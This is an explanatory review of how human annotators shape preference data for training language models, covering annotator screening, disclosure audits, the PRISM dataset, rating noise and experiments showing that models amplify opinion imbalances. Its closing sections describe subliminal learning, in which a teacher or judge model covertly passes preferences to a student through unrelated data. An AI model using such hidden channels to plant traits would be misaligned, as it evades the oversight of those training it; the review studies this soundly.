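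Such a test screens out people who are careless or have misunderstood the task, but it can also screen out people who understand the task and disagree with the researchers. A candidate who sees a passage about smacking a toddler as ordinary family life might not flag it as sensitive. If the researchers had flagged it, the candidate would lose a point, just as an inattentive candidate would.

Small differences in judgment between candidates can greatly change who gets hired. Suppose two equally large groups of careful candidates take a 50-item test, and passing requires at least 75% agreement with the researchers. Candidates in the first group have an 80% chance of agreeing on each item, and those in the second have a 70% chance. If the items are independent, about 81% of the first group pass but only about 22% of the second, so the first group outnumbers the second by almost four to one among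 those who pass. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's cutoffs were not strict. Ouyang and colleagues do not report who failed, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a similar shift happened there.

The other projects screened differently. In the summarization project, OpenAI kept annotators who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and dismissed the weakest performers. Nakano and colleagues gave prospective contractors a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. They also had every annotator do about 100 comparisons that the researchers had done themselves, and monitored agreement. For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues used data only from annotators who passed at least 75% of their comprehension checks, which were examples meant to have clear answers for anyone who understood the task. Such checks probably remove fewer dissenters than a test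 on sensitive material, although the researchers still decided which answers were clear.

Anthropic was an exception. Chalkidis reports that the HH-RLHF team selected the most productive workers on a crowdsourcing site and did not filter them by agreement. The team also let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit, hoping to get more varied data. The pool was still narrow in other ways, since all the annotators were based in the United States and 68% were White.

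Selecting annotators for agreement may not have improved the data. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of a set of comparisons, while annotators agreed with the researchers on 77%, so the researchers were an inconsistent standard. Leaving out the labels of annotators with low agreement also did not make the reward model more accurate. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group from the same companies without any screening. Its members agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened team. These figures give no sign that screening made annotators more consistent. They don't show that it made them less consistent either, because the two groups may have judged different answers.

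The unscreened group is also the best evidence that InstructGPT did not simply learn the tastes of the people who trained it. People in that group preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the training annotators did. In another test, Ouyang and colleagues divided the training annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested the models on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group.

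A gap of under three points suggests that most of what the reward models learned was common to the whole team. That is reassuring about individual quirks, but the team could still have shared a slant. The left-out annotators had passed the same screening, and even the unscreened ones came from the same hiring companies. The prompts were also unlikely to reveal differences in values, since only 1.1% of the reward model's training prompts asked for a moral judgment and 7.7% asked for opinionated content. A group with quite different politics might well have agreed with the team about a story or a summary.

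Researchers continued to shape the labels after hiring. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and they acknowledge that the model is aligned to their own preferences as well as the annotators'. They say they kept the team small partly to make this close contact easier. Sparrow's researchers wrote 5 to 10 practice tasks for annotators and showed them the correct answer and an explanation after each one. Labels from such a team reflect both the annotators' opinions and what they have learned the researchers want. PRISM links ratings to profiles of the people who gave them, but most projects released nothing comparable.

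### What later documents leave out

The audit by Chalkidis, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, shows how much of this information has since disappeared. It covers papers, technical reports and model descriptions for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. For each family, Chalkidis asked the same ten questions:

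1. What aims did the developer train the model toward?
2. Who chose those aims?
3. Which aim takes priority when two conflict?
4. What kind of feedback did annotators give?
5. How did the developer hire, select and prepare them?
6. Where did the prompts come from?
7. Did the developer filter the human judgments?
8. How many judgments did it collect?
9. How did it use them in training?
10. Did it publish them?

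Chalkidis graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete account by the standards of open science). Only the GPT, Claude and Llama families ever had detailed documents, all of them early. The answers about annotators follow.

| Model family | Fullest account of the annotators | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | InstructGPT: size of team, screening and survey | Nothing from GPT-4 onward |
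| Claude | 2022 paper: recruitment and demographics | Outside platforms engage and manage the workers |
| Llama | Llama 2: screening tests, but no headcount or demographics | Nothing |
| Gemini | Diversity considered for "certain" projects, with no figures | Nothing further |
| Gemma | Nothing | Nothing |
| Qwen | Nothing | Nothing |

Even the Llama 2 entry is uncertain, because the screening tests applied to the people who wrote example answers and may not have applied to those who compared answers.

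In all six families, the stated aims amount to helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, a scheme that Anthropic researchers proposed in 2021. The developers seem to have chosen these aims themselves, though for half of the families no document says so. Only Anthropic published its preference data. Developers disclosed less about their annotators as they collected more data, going from between 50,000 and 200,000 pairs in the early projects to millions in some later ones.

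Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline. Companies may want to protect trade secrets, or may have had nothing new to report about human feedback, and their reports now concentrate on reasoning and other new abilities. Developers have also replaced much of the human data with model-generated data. Meta's report on Llama 3 states that models generated most of the training data for this stage. The reports on GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not explain whether or how the developers used human judgments, so outsiders cannot establish how large the human seed was or who supplied it.

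A company that published little about its annotators could still have recruited thousands of them in dozens of countries. The early surveys are also a poor guide to later annotators. Chalkidis cites journalists who have reported since 2023 that companies outsource much of the annotation work, mainly to poorer countries, so today's annotators may be very different from Sparrow's British graduates.

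Only one person did the audit's grading, and the mistake about where InstructGPT's annotators lived shows how easily a detail can change between an appendix and a summary. The audit leaves out several developers, including Mistral and DeepSeek, and it stops in September 2025, so it can't show whether companies disclosed more in 2026. Skywork AI, which the audit also doesn't cover, was still disclosing some details in 2025, when it published the size and weekly output of its annotation team.

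## How much a label depends on the person who gives it

To find out whether different annotators would have labeled the same answers differently, researchers need ratings from many people whose backgrounds they know. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues gathered such ratings in late 2023 and describe them in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*.

### Fifteen hundred people and 21 models

The researchers used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Two samples of about 300 people each matched the British and American censuses by age, gender and ethnicity. The other 900 or so came from 33 smaller national studies. The participants were more varied than the annotators of earlier projects, but still mostly White, Western and educated.

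Each participant first answered questions about their background and how they wanted an AI to behave. Most then had six conversations: two on any topic, two on something important to them, and two on something that divides people where they live. Up to four of the 21 models replied to each opening message. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. Unlike InstructGPT's annotators, the participants had no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

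Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often participants scored each one above its rivals, and the order depended on who was rating. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall. A small Llama 2 model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. The order also depended on the topic. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

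Some of the regional shifts may be due to chance. When the researchers drew random groups of 100 participants, almost any of the ten leading models could rank first, and the regional groups outside Britain and the United States averaged fewer than 200 people. But participants' preferences also differed within groups of matching questions, such as one in which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. No model pleased everyone, and the most popular one among Americans was their favorite only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others.

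### One word, several wishes

Before the conversations, participants described in two to five sentences how an AI should always behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these descriptions by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them. The next most common values were friendliness and care (23%), usefulness (22%) and politeness (22%).

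Participants who asked for truth wanted different things. Some wanted the AI to present every side and let them decide. Others wanted claims that experts accept or that have passed peer review, and some wanted facts they thought political correctness had suppressed. Two annotators who both reward "truthful" answers could therefore label the same pair about a disputed subject in opposite ways. One participant asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and thought the accurate replies were propaganda.

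Participants openly disagreed about other wishes. About 15% mentioned whether an AI should seem human, and of these, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Limits on what an AI will say appeared in 11% of the descriptions, of which 65% favored limits and 23% opposed them. These opponents made up only 38 of the 1,500 participants, so a team of ten drawn at random would have a 77% chance of including none of them.

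These figures probably understate how many people hold each view, because the descriptions averaged only 40 words and people may leave out things they take for granted. Sorting the descriptions also depended partly on judgment. Two people who sorted the same tenth of them reached an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

People can also reward something different from what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found 12 replies that made factual claims. Nine of those replies contained at least one error. In two cases the participant chose the reply with the most mistakes.

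### Groups or individuals

If differences in labeling followed age, gender or race, a developer could deal with many of them by recruiting a balanced team. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found some group differences; for instance, men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for friendliness and care. But the researchers had no hypotheses in advance, and they tested their demographic categories on the same responses they had used to choose them, which makes chance patterns look stronger than they are.

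*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research on offensive and toxic language, which also found group differences. The effects seem strongest when a text concerns the annotator's own group. Sap and colleagues (2022), for example, chose texts about race and anti-Black attitudes in the United States and found that annotators' race affected how offensive they rated them. Pei and Jurgens (2023) used more general texts and found that older annotators rated them as more polite. But other researchers found no relevant link between ratings and annotators' backgrounds, and in several datasets that Hu and Collier (2024) examined, annotators' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in ratings.

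Orlikowski and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn these group patterns. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 American annotators had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment, and trained Llama 3 8B to predict each annotator's ratings. They gave one version of the model only the text, another the text and the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and a third the text and an arbitrary ID number for the annotator.

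Demographic details slightly improved the model's predictions on new texts rated by annotators from the training data, and ID numbers improved them much more. Giving the model both was no better than giving it the ID alone. Neither helped noticeably with annotators who were absent from the training data.

Even the small gain from demographics came mostly from identifying individual annotators. If only one annotator was, for example, a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description worked like an ID number, and the predictions for her improved. Descriptions that many annotators shared did not consistently improve predictions.

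The result is limited to annotators living in the United States, and the four characteristics did not include politics or religion. Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics. In a different setting, Fleisig and colleagues (2023) found that demographics predicted ratings better than annotator IDs did. These findings are compatible because groups can differ on average, especially on subjects that affect them, even if knowing someone's group reveals little about how that person will rate most texts.

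Seed labels from a few people keep most of those people's personal quirks, even when the team's demographics match the population's. Suppose demographic group explains a tenth of the variance in people's leanings on some question. Compared with choosing ten people at random, choosing a demographically balanced ten removes that tenth. This shrinks the typical gap between the team's average and the population's by only about 5%, because the gap is proportional to the square root of the variance. Choosing 20 people at random instead of ten would shrink it by about 29%.

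Balance still matters for people the team might otherwise leave out. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups from their American sample, found the model each group rated highest, and checked how well it suited everyone else. As groups shrank from 100 people to 10, they more often picked a model that the whole population liked less. Groups of 100 men also tended to choose worse models for everyone than mixed groups did. Groups of 100 White participants chose models that suited the whole population slightly better than those chosen by representative groups, but non-White participants were worse off, which an average score for the whole population would have hidden.

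### How much is personal in a preference pair

Orlikowski and colleagues predicted ratings of single texts, but a seed usually consists of comparisons. The difference matters because some people give high scores to everything. An annotator's ID number helps a model predict these high scores, but the habit doesn't affect which of two answers the person prefers.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared PRISM replies to the same prompt, so that a rater's overall generosity or strictness did not affect the results. They found strong shared tastes. Replies that were one standard deviation longer (a measure of the typical variation in length) scored 5.6 points higher on average, and a similar increase in refusals or disclaimers lowered the score by 2.1 points. Personal priorities had a weaker effect. People who gave higher priority to an attribute such as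 creativity or safety favored models that other participants considered strong on it, but by less than one point for a comparable change.

Some personal tastes lasted. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations valued length less in later ones. But six conversations per person were too few to measure such tastes well. Personal information improved predictions of a participant's preferred reply by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what participants liked in general improved them by 1.11 points.

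In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much the same when they tested trained models on people. They trained one Llama model on the pooled PRISM ratings and a second, personalized model that also learned something about each individual. Of the original participants, 530 returned in 2025 and compared replies without knowing which model had written them. They chose the personalized model's first reply 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, and the original Llama's 22.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what the participants had in common. More ratings per person might have widened the gap between the two trained models.

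When researchers have enough ratings from each person, the clearest difference between annotators is in their formatting preferences. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, although annotators as a whole strongly prefer lists. Annotators varied about twice as much on this as on any other feature. A small team could easily have too many or too few people who prefer paragraphs, and this imbalance would not reflect their morals or politics.

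### Opposite preferences in different datasets

Preferences differ more between whole datasets. Movva and colleagues took 10,000 pairs of answers from each dataset, had a language model mark which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and checked whether that answer tended to be the preferred one.

| Trait of the answer | Who favored it | Who marked it down |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant jokes | Reddit users, LMArena visitors | HH-RLHF annotators |
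| Informal, expressive tone | LMArena visitors | PRISM participants |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit users | Community Alignment annotators |

The sharpest conflict is still between LMArena and HH-RLHF over refusals, which lower an answer's chance of being chosen on LMArena by 31 percentage points. The votes against refusals also affect the models trained on them. A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on LMArena votes picked the right answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in a standard test, where guessing would give 25%. They then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs in which visitors had most clearly preferred unsafe content to a refusal. The retrained model scored 46.2% on safety and about the same as before on everything else.

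Datasets differ partly for reasons other than who annotated them. A visitor testing how far a chatbot will go has different aims from a paid worker with a safety task, and the same person might do both in one week. The prompts and candidate answers also differ. Community Alignment and PRISM gave annotators the same instruction to talk about their values, but PRISM's replies came from 21 models and often differed in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's replies came from one model asked for varied answers, so they differed more in content. A developer who knows only that two datasets conflict can't tell how much of the conflict comes from differences between the annotators.

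### Ratings with no opinion behind them

All these comparisons assume that a rating reflects something the person thinks, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it often doesn't. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

They propose four tests of whether a rating reflects a real preference.

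| What the researcher repeats | What inconsistent ratings suggest |
|---|---|
| The same item at another time | The person has no opinion on it |
| The same question in different words | The person forms an opinion on the spot, guided by the wording |
| The same two answers in the opposite order | The person is paying little attention |
| Several items about the same value | The person has no settled position |

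None of the tests detects people who understand the question differently but answer consistently. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean comforting would both pass.

Few datasets contain the repeated items that these tests need. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM that the same person had rated, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. They also used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were. In 281 cases, the same person rated two requests that the researchers considered equivalent. The two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of these cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

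The researchers also report that 36% of all similar pairs in PluriHarms received inconsistent ratings. That figure overstates how unreliable the annotators were, because more than half of the comparisons were between requests that the researchers themselves considered unequally harmful. Even the reactor requests may not have seemed equivalent. On average, annotators rated one about 15 points less harmful than the other, perhaps because it mentioned maximizing power output, which sounds more like ordinary engineering.

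A person's scores can vary while their choices stay the same. PRISM participants never saw the numbers behind the slider, and someone who scored every reply 20 points lower on a bad day would produce the same preference pairs. But choices are not very stable either. In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to score and rank the same four conversations. The highest-scoring conversation ranked first only 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

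People's general wishes seem steadier. When the PRISM-X participants saw their own descriptions of a good AI, written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This is a weaker test than asking for new descriptions, since it is easy to agree with one's own words, and 47% chose to edit the text. But the share of participants using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32% in those two years, so some change of mind would have been unsurprising.

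Also in PluriHarms, removing inconsistent annotators reversed 18.6% of majority harm verdicts, so the choice of annotators can decide the label. The new verdicts are not necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether the filtered labels produce a better reward model. The inconsistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, but this may partly reflect the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators could discard lenient opinions along with careless ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographics, ideology and personality explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not screen for it with a questionnaire.

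### What averages out in a small seed

Whether noise in a seed matters depends on whether it changes from label to label or stays with the person. Suppose that K people supply equal shares of N ratings. If σₚ is how much people's leanings vary and σₑ is how much one person's ratings vary by accident, the typical error in the seed's average is

$\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_p^2}{K} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{N}}$

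In an invented example, ten people give a seed of 2,000 ratings, with leanings that vary by 10 points and accidents that vary by 25. Although the accidents vary much more, they contribute an error of only 0.6 points, while the leanings contribute 3.2. Collecting another 2,000 ratings from the same ten people would hardly change the total error, but spreading the original 2,000 over 100 people would reduce the part due to leanings to 1 point. If a few people give most of the ratings, K should be the equivalent number of equal contributors, which was at most about 18 for WebGPT's 56 contractors.

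Random mistakes mostly average out in a seed of a few thousand labels, but the personal leanings of a small team mostly do not. Hiring more annotators does not reduce an error that many of them share. If half of them rate harm 13 points too low, the average stays 6.5 points too low.

Averaging also works only where the seed has many relevant labels. A model can learn from nearly every pair whether annotators like long answers, but perhaps only 20 pairs in 2,000 concern the punishment of children. With only 20 pairs, chance alone would produce an error of 5.6 points in the example above. A model that labels new pairs about smacking a toddler would repeat that error each time, whereas new annotators would make different mistakes that partly cancel out.

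Developers could measure how much of their annotators' disagreement is accidental by giving each annotator a few pairs twice. How often annotators change their own labels is an estimate of noise, and any further disagreement between annotators is an estimate of how much the label depends on the person.

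## Training experiments that vary whose opinions the data hold

Differences between annotators affect a model only if it learns them during training. To test whether it does, researchers keep the questions and the training method the same and change only whose opinions they use as answers.

### Mixing two groups' survey answers

The most systematic of these experiments is the survey-answer study by Liu and colleagues mentioned earlier (a different team from the one behind Skywork-Reward-V2). It uses OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the collection to compare models' opinions with those of American social groups.

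Liu and colleagues compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. That left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They trained on half of the questions, which they call "covered", and held back the "uncovered" half for testing. A language model reworded each covered question 25 times, so the 100 covered party questions became 2,500 training examples.

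They then built 11 versions of the training data for each pair of groups, raising the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. In the 60% version for party, for example, 60% of the examples give the Democrats' most common answer and 40% give the Republicans'.

Three pretrained models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) learned from this data through SFT, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above the average for that prompt. Here the model wrote eight answers. A weighted random draw selected a group, and an answer scored points only if it picked that group's option. Training always started with SFT, and every stage except the last used an evenly split corpus.

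To measure the result, the researchers counted the questions on which the model's answer matched the first group (n₁) and those on which it matched the second (n₂). The agreement score is

$A = \dfrac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$

and the amplification score shows how much further the model leans than its data. If p is the first group's share of the data, amplification is A − p when p is above 0.5 and p − A when p is below 0.5.

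After SFT on the data that was 60% Democratic, Llama's agreement score on covered questions was 0.72, meaning that 72% of the answers that matched either party matched the Democrats. Amplification was therefore 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. With 40% Democratic data, the score was 0.26, so the model exaggerated the Republican majority by 0.14.

The table gives the average amplification, in percentage points, across the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%. This average cannot exceed 25, because a model trained on 90% Democratic data, for example, can exceed that share by only 10 points.

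| Order of training | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

Amplification appeared on covered questions in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, group pair and training order. It persisted when the researchers added five general-knowledge questions for every opinion example, and when they started from models that already followed instructions.

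On uncovered questions, the models still moved toward the group with more examples, but by less than its share of the data, so the scores were negative. How far they moved depended on the subject. Averaged across all the mixtures, Llama's agreement score for party was 19 points from an even split on uncovered questions and 36 on covered ones. For education, the figures were 9 and 37. Training on college graduates' opinions about some issues apparently did little to help the model predict their opinions about others.

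### What the amplification scores measure

Part of the amplification arises because the test counts only the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. A model that learned the 60/40 split perfectly and gave the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question would score 1.0. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank for all five training orders, most for SFT, but did not disappear. The larger figure, based on top answers alone, may be more relevant to self-labeling, since self-labeling pipelines also tend to keep only the more likely answer.

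When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the data. Another model, GPT-5.4, had written the sample reasoning after being told which answer to defend, so the models were learning to argue for an assigned side rather than to weigh both sides fairly. They also became almost certain of their answers. Perhaps each piece of reasoning committed the model to one side, and that side varied between questions in roughly the proportions of the data. The models still learned a preference, but they no longer exaggerated it.

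The more serious problem is that the models answered with an option number. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, most of the effects reversed too, so a model trained on mostly Democratic answers looked more Republican. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect. The models had evidently learned, at least partly, which number to give rather than which opinion to express.

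A habit of choosing high numbers could explain some of the spread to uncovered questions. On 67% of the covered religion questions, the evangelicals' answer had a higher number than the other group's, so a model that had only picked up this habit would seem to have absorbed evangelical opinions. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes a design that should avoid this problem by turning each survey question into a chat message and each option into a written reply that argues for it.

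Both designs treat a group's most common survey answer as the group's opinion, which makes the groups look more opposed than they are. On many of the party questions, Democrats and Republicans spread their answers over the options in similar ways, and only the most popular option differs. The survey respondents also weren't judging a chatbot's replies, and real annotators' labels would be noisier and would often reflect style. The experiment is good evidence that training can pick up an imbalance in labels and exaggerate it, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be with labels from a real annotation team.

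### Undoing a preference

A developer who discovers a slant could try to train it away. Liu and colleagues tested this with 11 versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They trained each one for another round on every mixture of the party data.

A second round of SFT on data with a Democratic share between 40% and 60% always brought the model back to an even split, whatever its starting preference. DPO was much less effective. Evenly split data left the models close to where they had started, and a model with an extreme preference needed data with a clear majority from the other side. When training combined DPO and GRPO, some models did not return to an even split with any mixture. With SFT, DPO and GRPO in that order, this happened to 4 of 11 versions of Llama, 5 of Qwen and 8 of OLMo.

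That order had also produced the least amplification, so a method that adds little slant can still be poor at removing existing slant. Some of the difference between methods may come from the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model and was 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO and GRPO. Developers commonly use lower rates for these later methods, so the pattern may also occur in practice, but it doesn't show that DPO is inherently bad at undoing a preference.

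A corrected model may also be easier to push back toward its original leaning. Liu and colleagues took models that had gone through three stages of training and gave them 40 examples of the opposing party's answers to other questions. In models that had started out Republican and ended up Democratic, this flipped 83% of the answers that had matched the Democrats. In models that had been Democratic both after the first stage and at the end, it flipped 28%. With only two stages of training, the gap was smaller (37% versus 26%).

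*Value Drifts*, the study that traced most of a model's stances to SFT, also found that the direction of those stances depends on the SFT data. It used more ordinary data, from two datasets that people use to teach models to follow instructions. Bhatia and colleagues trained one set of models on WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and another on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. In WildChat, 72% of the relevant answers were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca supported the position in question. A small Llama model trained on WildChat became 38 percentage points more likely to give neutral answers about immigration, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. The same model trained on Alpaca became 15 points more likely to support immigration. In both cases, the stances came from another model's answers rather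 than from annotators.

Bhatia and colleagues also made 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposing stances and compared three methods of preference training on them. When they labeled the answers supporting immigration as better, DPO raised the small Llama model's support by 53 points. SimPO, a related method that doesn't compare the model with an earlier copy, raised it by 15 points. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains the model against a reward model and penalizes it for moving away from its earlier version, had no effect. Weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. When the labels favored opposition instead, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because SFT had left it unlikely to oppose immigration.

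Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Engels and colleagues that found the same pattern in the safety behavior of Google's Gemini. If the pattern holds generally, the written answers in a seed affect a model's opinions more than the comparisons do. In Yuan and colleagues' pipeline, those written answers would be the 3,200 top-ranked ones, since the later self-grading rounds used DPO.

### Training on ratings from different groups of people

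Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, come closer to real annotation. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Participants used a five-point scale for qualities such as toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. Many of the responses were objectionable because they came from a model without safety training.

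On average, men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement about toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on a reliability scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

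The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and repeated this with seven models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results.

| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Average difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
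| White instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences are statistically significant. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between training on men's ratings and training on women's. For emotional awareness, the effect of training was only 0.083, and the difference between training on liberals' ratings and training on conservatives' was more than half that.

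In each comparison, the group that judged the original responses more harshly produced the model with the better score. This may be because strict raters give a model a clearer signal about what to avoid. The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness. Its ratings agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but conservatives might rate a model trained on conservatives' ratings as more emotionally aware than GPT-4o-mini or those experts would. Ali and colleagues did not ask the original groups to rate the trained models, so it is unknown whether each group would prefer the model trained on its own ratings.

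This is the best evidence here for the second link, because the ratings came from real people and the differences between groups remained after training. It covers only one subject area and two countries, and it doesn't test amplification.

### Rating scales and disagreement

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of preparing the toxicity ratings for training.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
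|---|---|
| Keep every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Keep every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Keep every rating except neutral ones, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Average the ratings of each response | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use only the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating lowered toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Raters were unanimous on only about 15% of responses, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information that developers usually discard. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain most of the difference. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many examples as keeping one per response, but averaging, which also leaves one label per response, did almost as well. Majority voting seems to lose the strength of people's reactions. If two people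 find a response slightly acceptable and a third finds it vile, the majority label is simply "acceptable", whereas averaging lets the third person's strong reaction lower the score.

The experiment measured only toxicity, and lower toxicity doesn't mean that minority opinions were treated fairly. Averaging can help a minority that objects strongly but may do nothing for one that objects mildly.

### Opinions that travel through unrelated tasks

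In the experiments so far, the labels concerned the opinions or qualities that the researchers later measured. Liu and colleagues also tested whether labels on other subjects can pass on opinions. They had pairs of Llama teachers that leaned toward opposite groups answer 5,000 questions from each of three datasets: WinoGrande (common sense), MMLU (academic knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They then trained smaller student models on the teachers' answers and gave the students the survey questions.

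The students leaned the same way as their teachers, but only slightly. On covered questions, the two teachers in a pair differed in agreement by an average of 62.8 points. The difference between their students was 5.6 points for a small OLMo model, 3.6 for a small Llama and 1.5 for a small Qwen, or between 2% and 9% of the teachers' difference.

A gap of this size in a single pair could easily be chance, since agreement scores typically varied by 1 to 8 points when the researchers repeated their main experiment with different random seeds. The consistency of the result is more persuasive, since the average gap was positive for every dataset, training order, student and pair of groups.

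Option numbers could confound the results here too. WinoGrande asks for the answer "1" or "2", and the teachers' opinion training had distorted how often they chose each. In one pair, the share of "1" answers differed by 65 percentage points. A student could copy that habit and then appear to have opinions on a numbered survey. MMLU uses letters, but it includes questions from the humanities and social sciences, where a teacher's politics might affect its answers. The mathematics problems are the cleanest test because the teachers wrote out their solutions in ordinary text, and the preference still passed to the students.

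### Subliminal learning and its conditions

Researchers call this kind of transfer subliminal learning, a term from a 2025 paper by Cloud and colleagues. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used in that paper. Cloud and colleagues instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favorite animal, although its training data never mentioned animals.

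A possible explanation is that a model's behaviors are linked, so changing one can change others. The instruction to love cats slightly changes how likely the teacher is to produce particular numbers. If the student starts as the same model, training may most easily reproduce those numbers by changing the student in the same direction, which also strengthens its preference for cats. Earlier work therefore suggested that teacher and student need to start from the same weights, or at least similar ones.

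Nief and colleagues found further conditions for subliminal learning. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computation by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. A Qwen student trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, up from 9% before training. Without those instructions, the figure was 13%. Llama 3.1 showed no subliminal learning.

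The results of Liu and colleagues don't fit these conditions well. Their teachers were versions of Llama 3.1, and the largest effect appeared in an OLMo student, which comes from a different family. Either opinions can spread between models more easily than a fondness for animals, or the students were learning something more visible, such as a way of choosing options or wording solutions. The students were also trained with LoRA, and nobody has checked whether the effect persists with full training.

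### When a model only supplies the labels

In subliminal learning, the teacher writes the training data. A labeler reveals much less, because it only picks the better of two answers. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those choices are enough to pass on the labeler's preferences. A neutral student model wrote lists of numbers, and a judge model instructed to love a certain animal picked the "better" lists. Both were copies of the same Qwen model.

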